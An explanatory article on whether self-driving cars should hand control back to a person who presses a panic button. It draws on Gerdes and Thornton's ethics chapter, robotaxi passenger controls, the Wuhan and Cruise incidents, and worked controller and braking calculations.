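# Human override of autonomous vehicles: should a machine return control to a person who presses the panic button?

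## What is the panic-button question?

Human override of an automated vehicle means that a person takes priority over the automated driving system by turning a wheel, pressing a pedal or pushing a button. The system is the hardware and software that do all the driving while it is on. Whether a person should always have this power is an open question in engineering, law and ethics. The question is hardest to answer in an emergency, when the person may be frightened and badly informed and the system may be wrong.

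Suppose a woman is reading a book in the driver's seat while her car drives itself. She looks up and sees a van pulling out of a side road into her path. The car's sensors detected the van a second earlier, and its software has already planned to brake a little, steer round the van through the empty lane on the left, and steer back. She doesn't know about this plan, and she presses a red button on the dashboard. If the button gives her control, the automated driving system stops steering halfway through the swerve, and she has to finish the manoeuvre or think of a better one with a book still in her lap. If the button does nothing, the car carries on against the express order of the only person in it.

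Gerdes and Thornton (2016), who were both engineers at Stanford University, raised this problem at the end of *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a chapter on how to write ethical rules into a control algorithm as costs and constraints. The chapter first appeared in 2015 in a German volume, *Autonomes Fahren*. Its three paragraphs on override contain several claims, some stronger than others.

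### The override passage

Every autonomous vehicle that Gerdes and Thornton knew of had an emergency stop switch, or "big red button", which gave control back to the driver whenever the driver wanted it. They infer that the human has final authority in these vehicles, meaning the power to decide when human and machine disagree and the vehicle cannot follow both. But the vehicles they could have known were mostly research cars, and a switch on a prototype mainly shows that its builders did not yet trust the vehicle, which doesn't settle whether a finished product should have one.

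They then compare the switch with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Earlier in the chapter, they borrowed his ordering, which puts the protection of human life first, while warning that the laws are not a complete ethical framework. Under this ordering, a human command cannot override the duty to protect life. But a driver who can take control at any moment can do so when it will hurt somebody, so the switch conflicts with the ordering. They therefore ask whether it is ethical for the vehicle to return control to the driver when it predicts an imminent collision that could cause damage or injury.

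That wording covers more than one situation. In a handover, the machine transfers control to the human. In a takeover, the human resumes driving, whether or not the machine asked for it. The woman with the book starts the change herself, but a vehicle might also start it by issuing a transition demand (a request that the human take over) because its software has no options left. The effect of returning control also depends on whether the machine could still avoid the predicted collision. If it could, returning control may cause the crash; otherwise, it may change only who is at the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton do not separate these cases, but they also ask whether the human can take control "at will", which suggests that they mainly have the pressed button in mind.

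They add that the car and the driver will not perceive the road in the same way. The car senses in all directions at once and probably detects objects in the dark better than a person does, but the person can use experience to interpret what is there. Their chapter shows a photograph of a street with parked cars above the view from a laser scanner, and the two have little in common. They also note that software for recognising pedestrians and cyclists makes mistakes and may miss posture or which way someone is facing. A driver who sees a pedestrian step forward with his head turned away may therefore know something that the car does not. Either the car or the driver can also expect a collision that would not happen.

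Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a driver who has been busy with other things can understand the situation quickly enough to decide what to do, and then apply the right throttle, brake or steering. They offer no data on this, but the case for the panic button depends on the answer, because a right to take control does little for someone who cannot use it in time.

Their most contestable claim is that override is "essentially a deontological consideration", to be settled by a fixed rule rather than by weighing consequences, and that ultimate authority must lie with either the machine or the human. They do not say which, and they note that commercial aircraft have flown with both arrangements.

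It is hard to deny that either the human or the machine must have final authority at any single instant, since a car cannot swerve left and brake in a straight line at the same time. The claim is much less convincing over a whole journey. A designer could give the human final authority on an open road and withdraw it in the last second before an impact. Another option is envelope protection, which follows the human's commands only within limits the machine computes as safe. Gerdes knew this option well, having written a 2013 paper with Erlien and Fujita on safe driving envelopes for shared control, which the chapter lists in its references. Even envelope protection partly preserves the choice between human and machine authority, because the machine overrides the human at those limits.

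Gerdes and Thornton close by suggesting that the answer probably depends on whether society comes to see these vehicles as more capable cars or as robots with their own agency and responsibility. If people expect the vehicles to bear responsibility and make ethical decisions, they may have to cede more control to the vehicles. That would require trust, which would require some transparency about the vehicle's programmed priorities and a belief that its decisions in critical situations are reasonable. This condition is sensible, but it would not have helped the woman with the book, because a person can know a car's priorities and still not realize, on looking up from a page, that it is swerving.

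### Where the conflict lies

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer count off the three laws on his gloved fingers while he shelters from the sun on Mercury. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the first of them to a story he had published the year before. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, nor stand by while one comes to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
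3. A robot must protect its own existence, so long as this conflicts with neither of the other two.

In the debate about autonomous vehicles, Asimov's First Law serves as the life rule, which requires the machine to protect human life, and his Second Law serves as the command rule, which requires it to obey human orders. The Third Law, which requires a robot to protect itself, has little bearing on the panic-button question.

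Pressing the button is an order, and Asimov's Second Law requires the car to obey it unless obeying would injure someone. A car that followed Asimov's ordering would therefore check each press against its own forecast and ignore any press that it expected to end in injury. It would do so even if the driver, rather than the car, would then cause the crash, because the First Law also covers harm that a robot could have prevented and did not. The button that Gerdes and Thornton describe instead works every time, however good the car's forecast is.

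The woman presses the button because she wants to live, and the software swerves for the same purpose, so the conflict is over how to protect life rather than between obedience and life. An unconditional button puts her judgement of how to do that above the machine's, while Asimov's ordering does the reverse. The life rule doesn't settle which is right, because it sets a goal without specifying who should judge the means.

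In Asimov's *Runaround*, the robot's judgement overrides the human's, and the precedent is not encouraging. Asimov's laws act as potentials of varying strength, and a robot nicknamed Speedy is stuck circling a pool of selenium because a casually worded order exactly balances its unusually strong drive for self-preservation. The engineer Powell walks out into lethal sunlight so that the First Law will make Speedy break off and rescue him. The old, slow robot that carried him there follows. Its makers built it never to move without a human rider, which they sold as a safety feature, and Powell now orders it to stop. It keeps coming because he is in danger and no order can outweigh that. The robot is right about the danger, but Powell has already realised that it cannot get him back to the shade alive and that only Speedy can, and the laws give him no way to correct it. Speedy does reach him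 in time. Fiction is not evidence about cars, but the same problem applies to any machine that puts protecting life above obeying orders, because it acts on its own reading of the situation, which may be incomplete.

### Four things a button can do

Gerdes and Thornton write of an emergency stop switch that returns control to the driver, as if stopping the car and handing back control were the same act. They are nearly the same for an engineer in a test car, who has hands near the wheel and eyes on the road and brakes when the automation disengages. For someone reading a book, they are close to opposites, because she has nothing more to do if the car stops itself but has to start driving if it returns control to her.

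A panic button is a control that a person presses in alarm. Pressing it can have at least four different effects, depending on the design. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary reference document from an engineering standards body, provides terms that help distinguish them.

- The button can return control. The automated driving system disengages and the woman becomes the driver, in the middle of the swerve. This is the only one of the four that puts the steering in her hands, and the only one that needs a wheel, pedals and a person on board who is fit to use them.

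- It can stop the vehicle at once, in its current path. She decides that the car stops, and the machine does the braking. In her case this cancels the swerve, so everything turns on whether the car can stop short of the van. A stationary car is also a danger to whoever comes up behind. Gerdes and Thornton make this point about a different case, in which a car halts behind an obstruction and the two together form a larger obstacle for the traffic that follows.

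- It can request a safe stop. The vehicle then carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, by which it brings itself to the safest stop available when it cannot or should not continue. The machine keeps the driving task and chooses the time and place, so the car would round the van first and then pull over. If its sensors have the scene right, the command rule and the life rule no longer collide: she gets her stop a few seconds late and nobody is hurt. If she has seen something that the sensors missed, those seconds are the ones that matter.

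- It can call a person somewhere else. The call alone does not alter the car's course, and a van at close range leaves no time for a conversation. What the remote person can do varies too. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a human supplies information or advice and the automated driving system goes on driving, from remote driving, in which the distant human steers and brakes and has the authority to overrule the system.

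Much of the disagreement over whether a car should "obey" its panic button comes from people picturing different items on this list. Gerdes and Thornton's ethical question, as worded, is only about returning control.

### Cars with a driver's seat and cars without

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to the roles of the human and the system. Up to Level 2, a human drives and must supervise any assistance throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3, a person, usually in the driver's seat, must still respond to a transition demand (which SAE International calls a "request to intervene"). At Levels 4 and 5, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, so it needs no one in reserve, and everyone on board counts as a passenger, even someone behind the wheel. Level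 4 works only under set conditions, such as within one city district, while Level 5 has no such limits.

These roles affect what an override does. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to give up control immediately when the person in reserve asks, because she may have to deal with a failure that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay. It might release the wheel only gradually in a tight curve, as the driver's steering shows that she is fully engaged, or keep control until the car has left a high-speed convoy whose gaps are too small for a human to manage safely. A designer may even bar the user from taking over after a fault, to reduce the risk of a crash. So by 2021 the profession's own terminology allowed for vehicles without the unconditional button that Gerdes and Thornton had found everywhere, though it described these designs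 as possible without arguing that any of them was right.

A vehicle's automation level does not determine whether it has a driver's seat. A Level 4 system can be a motorway feature in an ordinary car, or it can run a vehicle that a person may also choose to drive for the whole trip. It can also run a vehicle meant only for driverless service, with no wheel or pedals, or with ones that do not work in normal operation. For vehicles that no occupant can drive, SAE International gives the example of an emergency stop lever. When a passenger pulls it, the system either makes a safe stop, for example on a shoulder if there is one, or stops in its path.

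Private fleets in China and the United States had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to an International Energy Agency figure reported in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A passenger in the back seat cannot reach a steering wheel, so a panic button can stop the car or summon help but cannot let her drive.

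## What do the emergency buttons in driverless cars do?

In May 2014 Google unveiled a small electric prototype car with two seats, a top speed of 25 mph and no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Google had been testing its software in ordinary Lexuses. Associated Press' *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014) reported that Google changed its approach because employees who used the Lexuses relaxed so much that they might not be ready to take over in an emergency. Google decided to build a car that would not need a person to take over. Its announcement, *Just press go*, said the cars had no wheel or pedals "because they don't need them".

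The passenger in Google's self-driving car had a red "e-stop" button for emergencies, according to The Independent's *Google unveils plans for first self-driving cars*. The earliest test cars also kept a wheel and pedals because the law required them, as The Christian Science Monitor reported.

The button drew criticism at once. Edwards, in *Here's The Most Obvious, Terrifying Flaw In Google's Self-Driving Car Prototype*, pointed out that a driver whose brakes fail in an ordinary car can still shift into a low gear, pull the handbrake, or steer onto a grassy median and crash there fairly safely. Google's passenger could only press the button and hope it worked, and would be pressing it because the car was already malfunctioning.

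Edwards is right that if one computer both drives the car and reads the button, a failure of that computer disables both. A stop button therefore needs its own path to the brakes. His list of alternatives is less convincing. Steering a car without brakes onto a median takes a practised driver who is already watching the road, and Google had removed the steering wheel because its own staff were not doing so.

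Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, now carries the public in Las Vegas in cars without manual controls. *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light* (Funk and O'Neil, 2026) reports that in July 2026 US regulators cleared the way for Zoox to charge for rides in such a car.

### Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Apollo Go

Three of the large operators publish instructions for passengers: Waymo's *In-car features*, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), which covers Tesla's two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Bryant Walker Smith's *Comparing Robotaxis* is a useful passenger account of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. It describes several rides he took with Apollo Go in Wuhan and with Waymo in San Francisco in early 2025.

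| Car | What a passenger can press | What the car then does | How long it takes | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" on the screen or in the app; "Support" | Finds a safe spot and stops, unless the passenger cancels | Sometimes several minutes and several blocks, in Smith's experience | Waymo's support staff, who may also call the passenger |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen; Emergency Call Button overhead | Pulls over when it is safe. The call button only places a call | No set time; may not be immediate | Zoox's support staff, not the emergency services |
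| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app; Stop button overhead; door lever, pulled fully up | Pulls over at the roadside. The lever stops the car in its lane, or may make it pull over at high speed | As soon as safely possible; longer on a highway | Tesla's support staff, after a press of the Stop button |
| Apollo Go (early 2025) | Support button, with a choice of "SOS" or general support; new destination in the app | Drives to a fixed drop-off point. Smith found no way to order an earlier stop himself | Depends on the next drop-off point | Baidu's support staff |

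None of these controls lets the passenger steer or brake. Most of them request a safe stop, so if the woman with the book had been riding in a Waymo, the car would have missed the van or hit it before "Pull over" had any effect. A car at 30 mph covers half a mile in a minute, so a wait of several minutes can take a passenger far from where she wanted to get out.

Waymo's cars have a steering wheel, and the Jaguars that Smith rode in left it uncovered, with room for a passenger in the seat beside it. Turning the wheel is the most direct way to override an ordinary car, but touching it in a Waymo doesn't give the passenger control. According to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*, the ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or sits in the driver's seat.

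Zoox cars have separate controls for calling staff and for stopping. Pressing the Emergency Call Button connects the passenger to a member of staff, perhaps after a brief delay, who can deal with the problem, ask the car to pull over or alert first responders. If the passenger touches "Pull Over" instead, staff confirm the request over the car's audio system before the car looks for a place to stop. This helps prevent a child from stopping the car by accident, but it also means a frightened passenger has to talk to staff before the car will stop. Zoox tells anyone in a life-threatening emergency to dial 911, and its cars have emergency handles for opening the doors by hand.

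Tesla's instructions are the most detailed of these and the hardest to follow in a hurry. In one place they reserve the Stop button for emergencies, and in another they list it among the ways to end a ride when the situation is "not immediately dangerous". Pressing it requests that the car pull over. For a passenger in imminent danger, or one whose request has not worked, the quicker method is to pull the door lever firmly all the way up, which opens the door and makes the car stop in its lane. A light pull does not end the ride, and on a highway even a full pull may only make the car start to pull over. Few passengers in an emergency are likely to work out that the Cybercab control most like Google's e-stop is the door lever rather than the button labelled "Stop".

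The lever partly addresses Edwards's objection because it releases the door mechanically, so a passenger can get out of a car that has lost power. But stopping a moving car still depends on the car responding to the open door.

The risk of misuse gives operators a reason to make the fastest stop hard to reach. *Passenger-initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), an industry paper on vehicles built for driverless service, proposed a stop feature for emergencies such as a cabin fire, violence between passengers, a bridge collapse or an earthquake. It treated any use outside an emergency as misuse that companies should discourage through design or policy. In each of its examples, the passenger knows about something that the driving software may not detect. None involves a passenger who thinks the car is driving badly, which is the central case in the panic-button question. The German operator MOIA warns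 that riders who misuse its red SOS/Stop button may lose their place in its test programme. Such warnings probably reduce false alarms, but they may also make a passenger hesitate when the danger is real.

### Who answers the call

A passenger who presses a help button is usually asking someone in an office to act for her, and what that person can do depends on the company. SAE International distinguishes two forms of remote help, remote driving and remote assistance, and Smith found examples of both when he compared two services. When an Apollo Go car needs help, a remote driver at Baidu's support centre in Wuhan steers, brakes and accelerates it with controls like those in a car. Waymo says its remote assistants give the automated driving system advice or information but do not steer or brake in real time.

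Smith sometimes suspected that a remote driver was driving, but he could not be certain. On one congested freeway, his Apollo Go car got stuck between two streams of merging traffic until, he believed, a remote driver got it out. At times like this, the car drove more assertively and the steering wheel moved more gradually.

Remote driving gives someone outside the car the override that the passenger lacks, but that person may not respond. Smith argues that an Apollo Go car counts as Level 4 only if it can reach a safe stop by itself when the remote driver fails to act. If it would be left in a dangerous position while it waited, Level 3 would arguably be the better label. He suggests that a Waymo car may also fall short of Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not. The usual example of a safe stop has always been on the shoulder or somewhere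 else out of traffic, but Smith thinks the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused".

The customer-service agent is often a different person from the remote driver or assistant, and has fewer powers. Smith reached an agent within several seconds in both services. Waymo's agent could tell the car to pull over but could not open or close its windows. Apollo Go's agent spoke only Chinese, and Smith did not test whether that agent could stop the car.

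Some companies also put an employee on board. Zoox's test vehicles carry a trained safety operator who can take control immediately (Zoox, 2025). This is essentially the arrangement Gerdes and Thornton described, and it is still used where the person with the override is there to watch the road.

Tesla's early Robotaxi service in Austin used ordinary Model Y cars with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor had a "Stop in Lane" control, while riders could only call support or ask the car to pull over, according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*. In one ride Teslarati described, the car seemed to have trouble with a delivery truck that was parking in front of it, and the monitor pressed "Stop in Lane". The monitor's job was to judge whether stopping on the spot was wise, so Tesla had some reason to keep the control from riders. But when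 Tesla later built a car with no driver's seat, it let riders trigger a similar stop with the door lever and warned them that doing so could lead to accidents and death.

### When the car would not stop, or stopped in the wrong place

By September 2025, a Tesla Robotaxi in Austin had provided a mild example of a car that does not stop when it should. InsideEVs' *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* describes a Model Y that circled a busy car park, unable to find the exit. The safety monitor in the front seat did nothing, and the passenger, who was on his 16th Robotaxi ride, had to call support. Nobody was hurt, but the case is evidence against assuming that a human on board will step in, since the monitor was there for that purpose.

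The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026), which drew on the rider's posts, describes a more dangerous ride in Dallas in April 2026. A Tesla Robotaxi missed its exit, drove onto a highway and then tried to pull over while other vehicles passed at 80 to 90 mph. The screen showed that the car was looking for a safe place to pull over. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later. The speeds are the rider's estimate, but the case shows that pulling over can be the frightening part of a ride. On a fast road, passengers may want the car to keep going until the next exit, but no button on board lets them request that.

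The largest failure so far came in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), and attributed the stoppage to a system fault. Some cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) wrote that passengers spent up to two hours in them.

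Stops affected passengers differently depending on where they happened. Associated Press (2026) described one car that halted just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but none came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually opened the door and got out. Other passengers had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to leave their cars.

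A man surnamed Lu, stranded on the ring road, told City News Service (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*) that large trucks sped past on either side and that he could not get through on the car's SOS system. His video showed repeated calls to the number on the rear screen disconnecting on their own. He reached customer service on another line, waited nearly an hour for a specialist who never came, and called the police. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) describes a passenger, probably the same man, who made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before someone answered and told him to stay in the car. A woman surnamed Zhou waited an hour and a half on an elevated road before passing traffic police rescued her, and Apollo Go charged her the full fare.

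Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, but the stoppage is evidence of danger. It shows that an emergency button can fail when the most people need it. A call button that works well for one passenger in difficulty may not work for a hundred at once, and a fault that stops the whole fleet causes such a surge of calls. Another mass stoppage occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut brought many Waymo cars to a standstill.

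Lu's car was moved when police arrived with an Apollo Go driver, who drove it off the elevated road. When a car has been standing in traffic for an hour, there is plenty of time to find out whether someone on board can drive and is sober, which there isn't during a swerve. None of the four services lets a passenger take over in this situation, and a Zoox or a Cybercab has no steering wheel. Caution is reasonable, since a passenger may have no licence and would have to pull out into fast traffic, but these concerns are different from the usual argument about reaction times.

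Sometimes the danger comes from people outside the car, as it did for the Waymo passengers in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. A Waymo spokesperson said riders can call 911 through the app, speak to support staff or change the destination. But if a harasser is standing in front of the car, changing the destination will not get it moving, and pulling over would leave the passenger next to the harasser.

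### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 happened because a car moved when it should have stayed still, unlike the cars in Wuhan, which failed to move. The car had no one on board and belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled.

That night a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing the street near the junction of Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but could not avoid hitting her, and it stopped with her underneath. The Nissan driver fled.

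After stopping, the Cruise car began to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after some collisions to avoid blocking traffic. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching roughly 7 mph, before stopping again with her still underneath. She had serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car left its lane because its software had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. The software was programmed to leave the lane after a side impact of that kind. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track her as a person. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

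California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It held that the second movement had increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some, and it accused Cruise of failing to disclose that movement at their first meeting. Cruise disputed the accusation but halted its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

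The Cruise crash suggests that a request for a safe stop does not always resolve the conflict between obeying a passenger and protecting life. The car was automatically pulling over when it dragged the woman, so a passenger who felt the bump and pressed "Pull over" would have been asking for the manoeuvre that was harming her. Only an order to stay exactly where it was could have helped, and the passenger would have had to give it within seconds, too quickly for a call to support staff. On the Wuhan ring road, however, such an order would have been useless because the cars were already stationary.

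Stopping in the lane and pulling over therefore both have dangers. Waymo tells riders that its car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road, depending on which its system assesses as safer. That rule is sensible if the car has correctly identified its surroundings, but the Cruise car had not. Designers who treat stopping as the safe response to every alarm also have to consider what is behind the car, what is under it, and who can move it afterwards.

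## When do obeying a person and protecting life conflict?

An automated car's controller, the software that calculates how much to steer and brake, compares numbers that engineers choose long before anyone presses a button. The car has no written rule about obedience, so whether it obeys the woman with the book or overrules her depends on those numbers and on what the car predicts will happen next.

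### How a controller ranks its goals

Gerdes and Thornton start from optimal control, a method first developed for rockets. The controller predicts where different steering, throttle and brake commands would take the car over a short stretch of time, gives each predicted path a cost, and chooses the commands with the lowest cost. For a car that only has to follow its lane smoothly, the cost J is:

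J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the distance between the predicted path and the desired path at the i-th moment, and δ is the steering angle. The first sum measures how far the car strays from the desired path, and the second measures how much the steering angle changes from one moment to the next. C₁ and C₂ are weights. If C₂ is large, the car drifts a little off the desired path to keep the steering gentle, and if C₂ is small, it corrects sharply.

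Gerdes and Thornton prefer to make collision avoidance a constraint, a condition that every permitted path has to meet, rather than add collisions to J as a term with an enormous weight. The controller then looks for the lowest J among the paths that hit nobody, however abrupt the steering has to be. Gerdes and Thornton argue that making one weight many orders of magnitude larger than another causes numerical problems and may lead to sudden or extreme movements. They also object that a weight hides the real priority, because it implies that enough smooth steering could justify hitting a pedestrian.

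Sometimes no such path exists. The controller still has to send some command to the brakes, so engineers add a slack variable, a number that measures how far the car breaks a constraint. Instead of requiring a clearance of at least 2 m from an obstacle, the controller requires at least 2 − s metres and pays a very high price for every bit of s. When s is zero, the constraint holds in full. If engineers put different prices on different constraints, the car breaks the cheapest one first, and this produces a ranking. Gerdes and Thornton propose the following one, which they model on Asimov's laws:

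1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break the first rule.
3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding it would break either of the first two.

Gerdes and Thornton replaced harm with collisions in this list because a car can sort objects into types with current sensors but cannot reliably forecast injuries. They accept that the result will sometimes be worse overall, for example when the car causes heavy property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. Their version of the life rule is also narrower than Asimov's, since it requires the car to avoid starting a collision but not to intervene in other people's collisions.

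Traffic laws rank lower, and Gerdes and Thornton would have the car weigh most of them against other goals, since human drivers do much the same. In their simulations, a car that is never allowed to cross lane markings stops permanently when it meets an obstacle in its lane. If crossing them only carries a penalty, the car goes around the obstacle by the other lane or the shoulder, choosing the clear route with the smaller penalty.

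Ranking a controller's goals by penalty does not guarantee that the higher goal will win. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a controller with four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The penalty for breaking a safety constraint is about a hundred million times that for breaking an efficiency constraint. Only the car's physical limits, such as its maximum braking, are absolute. They warn that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a breach in a higher one. In simulations of 150 recorded traffic scenes, the controller gave up some of its safe distance from other road users on about 2.5% of time steps, which does not necessarily mean that it hit anyone.

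Part of the reason is how the penalty grows with the size of the breach. Suppose each metre of clearance given up reduces the controller's other penalties by b. If the penalty for a breach of s metres is ρs², the controller gives up b/(2ρ) metres, which is tiny when ρ is large but never zero. If the penalty is ρs, it gives up nothing as long as ρ is larger than b. Hajieghrary and colleagues chose the squared penalty because it made the calculations more reliable, and a car has to finish them many times a second. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) takes a stricter approach. Its controller first tries to satisfy every rule, and if that is impossible, it drops the least important ones and tries again. In one example, it drops only the minimum speed rule, and the car stops behind a parked vehicle.

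### Adding the human command

Gerdes and Thornton discuss the red button but do not include it in their equations. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) describes a controller for remote driving that includes something close to it in its equations. The controller penalizes the square of the difference between the operator's steering angle and the car's, and does the same for speed. One constraint limits how far the software may depart from the operator's steering, so that its interventions do not surprise her, and another forbids hitting obstacles. Both have slack variables, which allow the constraints to be relaxed. The software has final authority. Saparia and colleagues tested it only in simulation, with a computer model in place of the operator.

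The same method works for a panic button. Once the woman presses it, the controller gets a new constraint, that the car's steering and braking must match hers, and breaking this constraint carries its own penalty. Who has final authority then depends on where that penalty ranks in the list.

If obeying the person who pressed the panic button ranks above every other rule, the car follows her commands even into a cyclist. If it ranks below all three collision rules, the car obeys her only as long as it predicts no collision of any kind, so it would not obey an order to swerve into a plastic bin. An engineer could also rank her commands between the second and third rules. The car would then let her drive into a hedge but not into a van or a pedestrian. In all these designs, she could still order the car to cross a double yellow line, because her commands rank above traffic laws.

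A red panic button switches the controller off, so the car no longer takes the harm of a collision into account. A controller that has to decide whether to hand over control must therefore treat the handover as one of its options and predict what happens afterwards, including the time when nobody is braking. If it assumes that a perfect driver takes over instantly, it will hand control to a passenger who is reading a book in situations where she has no chance of preventing a crash.

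### A car with half a second to spare

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) when it detects an obstacle 35 m ahead. It can brake at 8 m/s², so its stopping distance is v²/2a, which is 400/16, or 25 m. That leaves 10 m to spare, which the car covers in half a second at 20 m/s, so it can stop in time if it starts braking within half a second.

Now the woman presses the button, and the handover costs one second in which neither she nor the car brakes. (One second is an assumption, and probably a kind one to somebody who has been reading.) The car covers 20 m in that second, leaving 15 m. With a delay of t seconds, the speed at impact is:

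v_impact = √(v² − 2a(d − vt))

With a one-second delay, this is √160, so the car hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s, or 28 mph. The car crashes if it ranks her command above collision avoidance and returns control. With the opposite ranking, it keeps control, stops two and a half seconds later with 10 m to spare, and can then give her control.

If the obstacle were 60 m away, the two rankings would lead to the same action. The car could lose a second to the handover and still have 40 m to stop, provided that she then braked properly. The command rule and the life rule therefore conflict only when the delay is longer than the margin. Most presses of a panic button probably don't create this conflict, since a car spends most of a journey more than half a second from a crash. However, people are likely to be alarmed more often when the margin is short.

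Damage grows quickly once the delay exceeds the margin. A delay of 0.6 seconds, a tenth of a second too long, means an impact at 5.7 m/s. A handover can also make an unavoidable crash worse. If the obstacle is 20 m away, immediate braking reduces the impact speed to 8.9 m/s, while a one-second handover leaves it at 20 m/s. Gerdes and Thornton's question about an imminent collision therefore matters even when the car cannot prevent the collision.

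In this example, much of the conflict arises because the car doesn't brake during the one-second handover. If it brakes fully instead, after one second it has slowed to 12 m/s and has 19 m left, of which it needs 9 m to stop. The spare distance is still 10 m, but at the lower speed it lasts 0.83 seconds, so she has more time than at the start. The car delays giving her control of the brakes, but she then takes over a problem she may be able to solve. Whether a designer should divide control in this way, or go further and limit her commands to a safe range, depends on how well people cope with the arrangement.

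### When the car is mistaken

Now suppose the obstacle is only a reflection that the sensors have mistaken for a solid object. The woman can see that the road ahead is clear and presses the button, but if the car ranks collision avoidance above her command, it keeps braking from 20 m/s to a standstill. The driver of a car following 20 m behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes just as hard. The two cars collide at a closing speed of 12 m/s, almost the same as in the crash that followed the handover. The automated car's unnecessary braking caused this collision, and a button that returned control before the braking began would have prevented it.

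The opposite mistake is to miss a real obstacle. The woman sees a pedestrian 35 m ahead, but the car does not detect him. If she does not intervene, the car hits him at 20 m/s. If she takes control after one second and brakes fully, she hits him at 12.6 m/s, with 40% of the energy, so the one-second handover that turned a safe stop into a crash in the earlier case makes this crash less severe. If she takes control after half a second, she stops in time.

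A car that puts protecting life before obedience would usually still obey her here, because it predicts no collision and so has no reason to refuse. The danger arises when it predicts that obeying would cause harm. Suppose she calls for full braking with a van close behind. The car hasn't detected the pedestrian, so it predicts a rear-end collision if it brakes and no collision if it doesn't. It refuses her command and hits the pedestrian at full speed.

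| What is ahead | Car refuses her when it predicts a collision | Car always returns control, at a cost of one second |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle that the car has detected | Stops with 10 m to spare | Hits it at 12.6 m/s |
| A phantom | Brakes for nothing; a following car may hit it at a closing speed of 12 m/s | Drives on |
| A pedestrian whom the car has missed | Returns control and hits him at 12.6 m/s, or refuses and hits him at 20 m/s | Hits him at 12.6 m/s |

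A car can apply the rule to protect life only when it predicts harm. Putting that rule above obeying a person therefore means trusting the car's predictions, and the case for this depends on how often those predictions are wrong.

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, analyzed how such errors affect the case for letting a machine act without permission. Suppose the traffic is unsafe and the driver has done nothing. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer judges both facts correctly, so its chance of success is the product of those two probabilities. A warning succeeds only if the driver also heeds it, which multiplies the result by a third probability. Automatic braking therefore always does at least as well as a warning when the danger is real. False alarms are equally likely in both designs, but false braking can get the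 car hit from behind, while a false warning is a nuisance.

When real dangers are rare, a large share of even an accurate detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a real obstacle appears in one moment out of 10,000, and a car detects 99% of real obstacles but reports a phantom obstacle in one clear moment out of 10,000. In a million moments, it would detect 99 of the 100 real obstacles and report about 100 phantoms, so about half of its alarms would be false. These figures are invented, and a real car can check an object over several moments before it brakes hard, but waiting uses up the half second. A designer who wants fewer phantoms usually has to accept later braking or more missed obstacles.

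Moving traffic is even harder to predict, because the other drivers have not yet decided what to do. The controller in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning in Dense Highway Traffic* (2023) bases its collision constraints on estimates of where the surrounding vehicles will go. When a vehicle does something else, its optimization problem may have no solution, and the controller needs slack variables to keep working. The results from Hajieghrary and colleagues do not include the sensing part of this difficulty, because their simulator gave the controller the exact position of everything.

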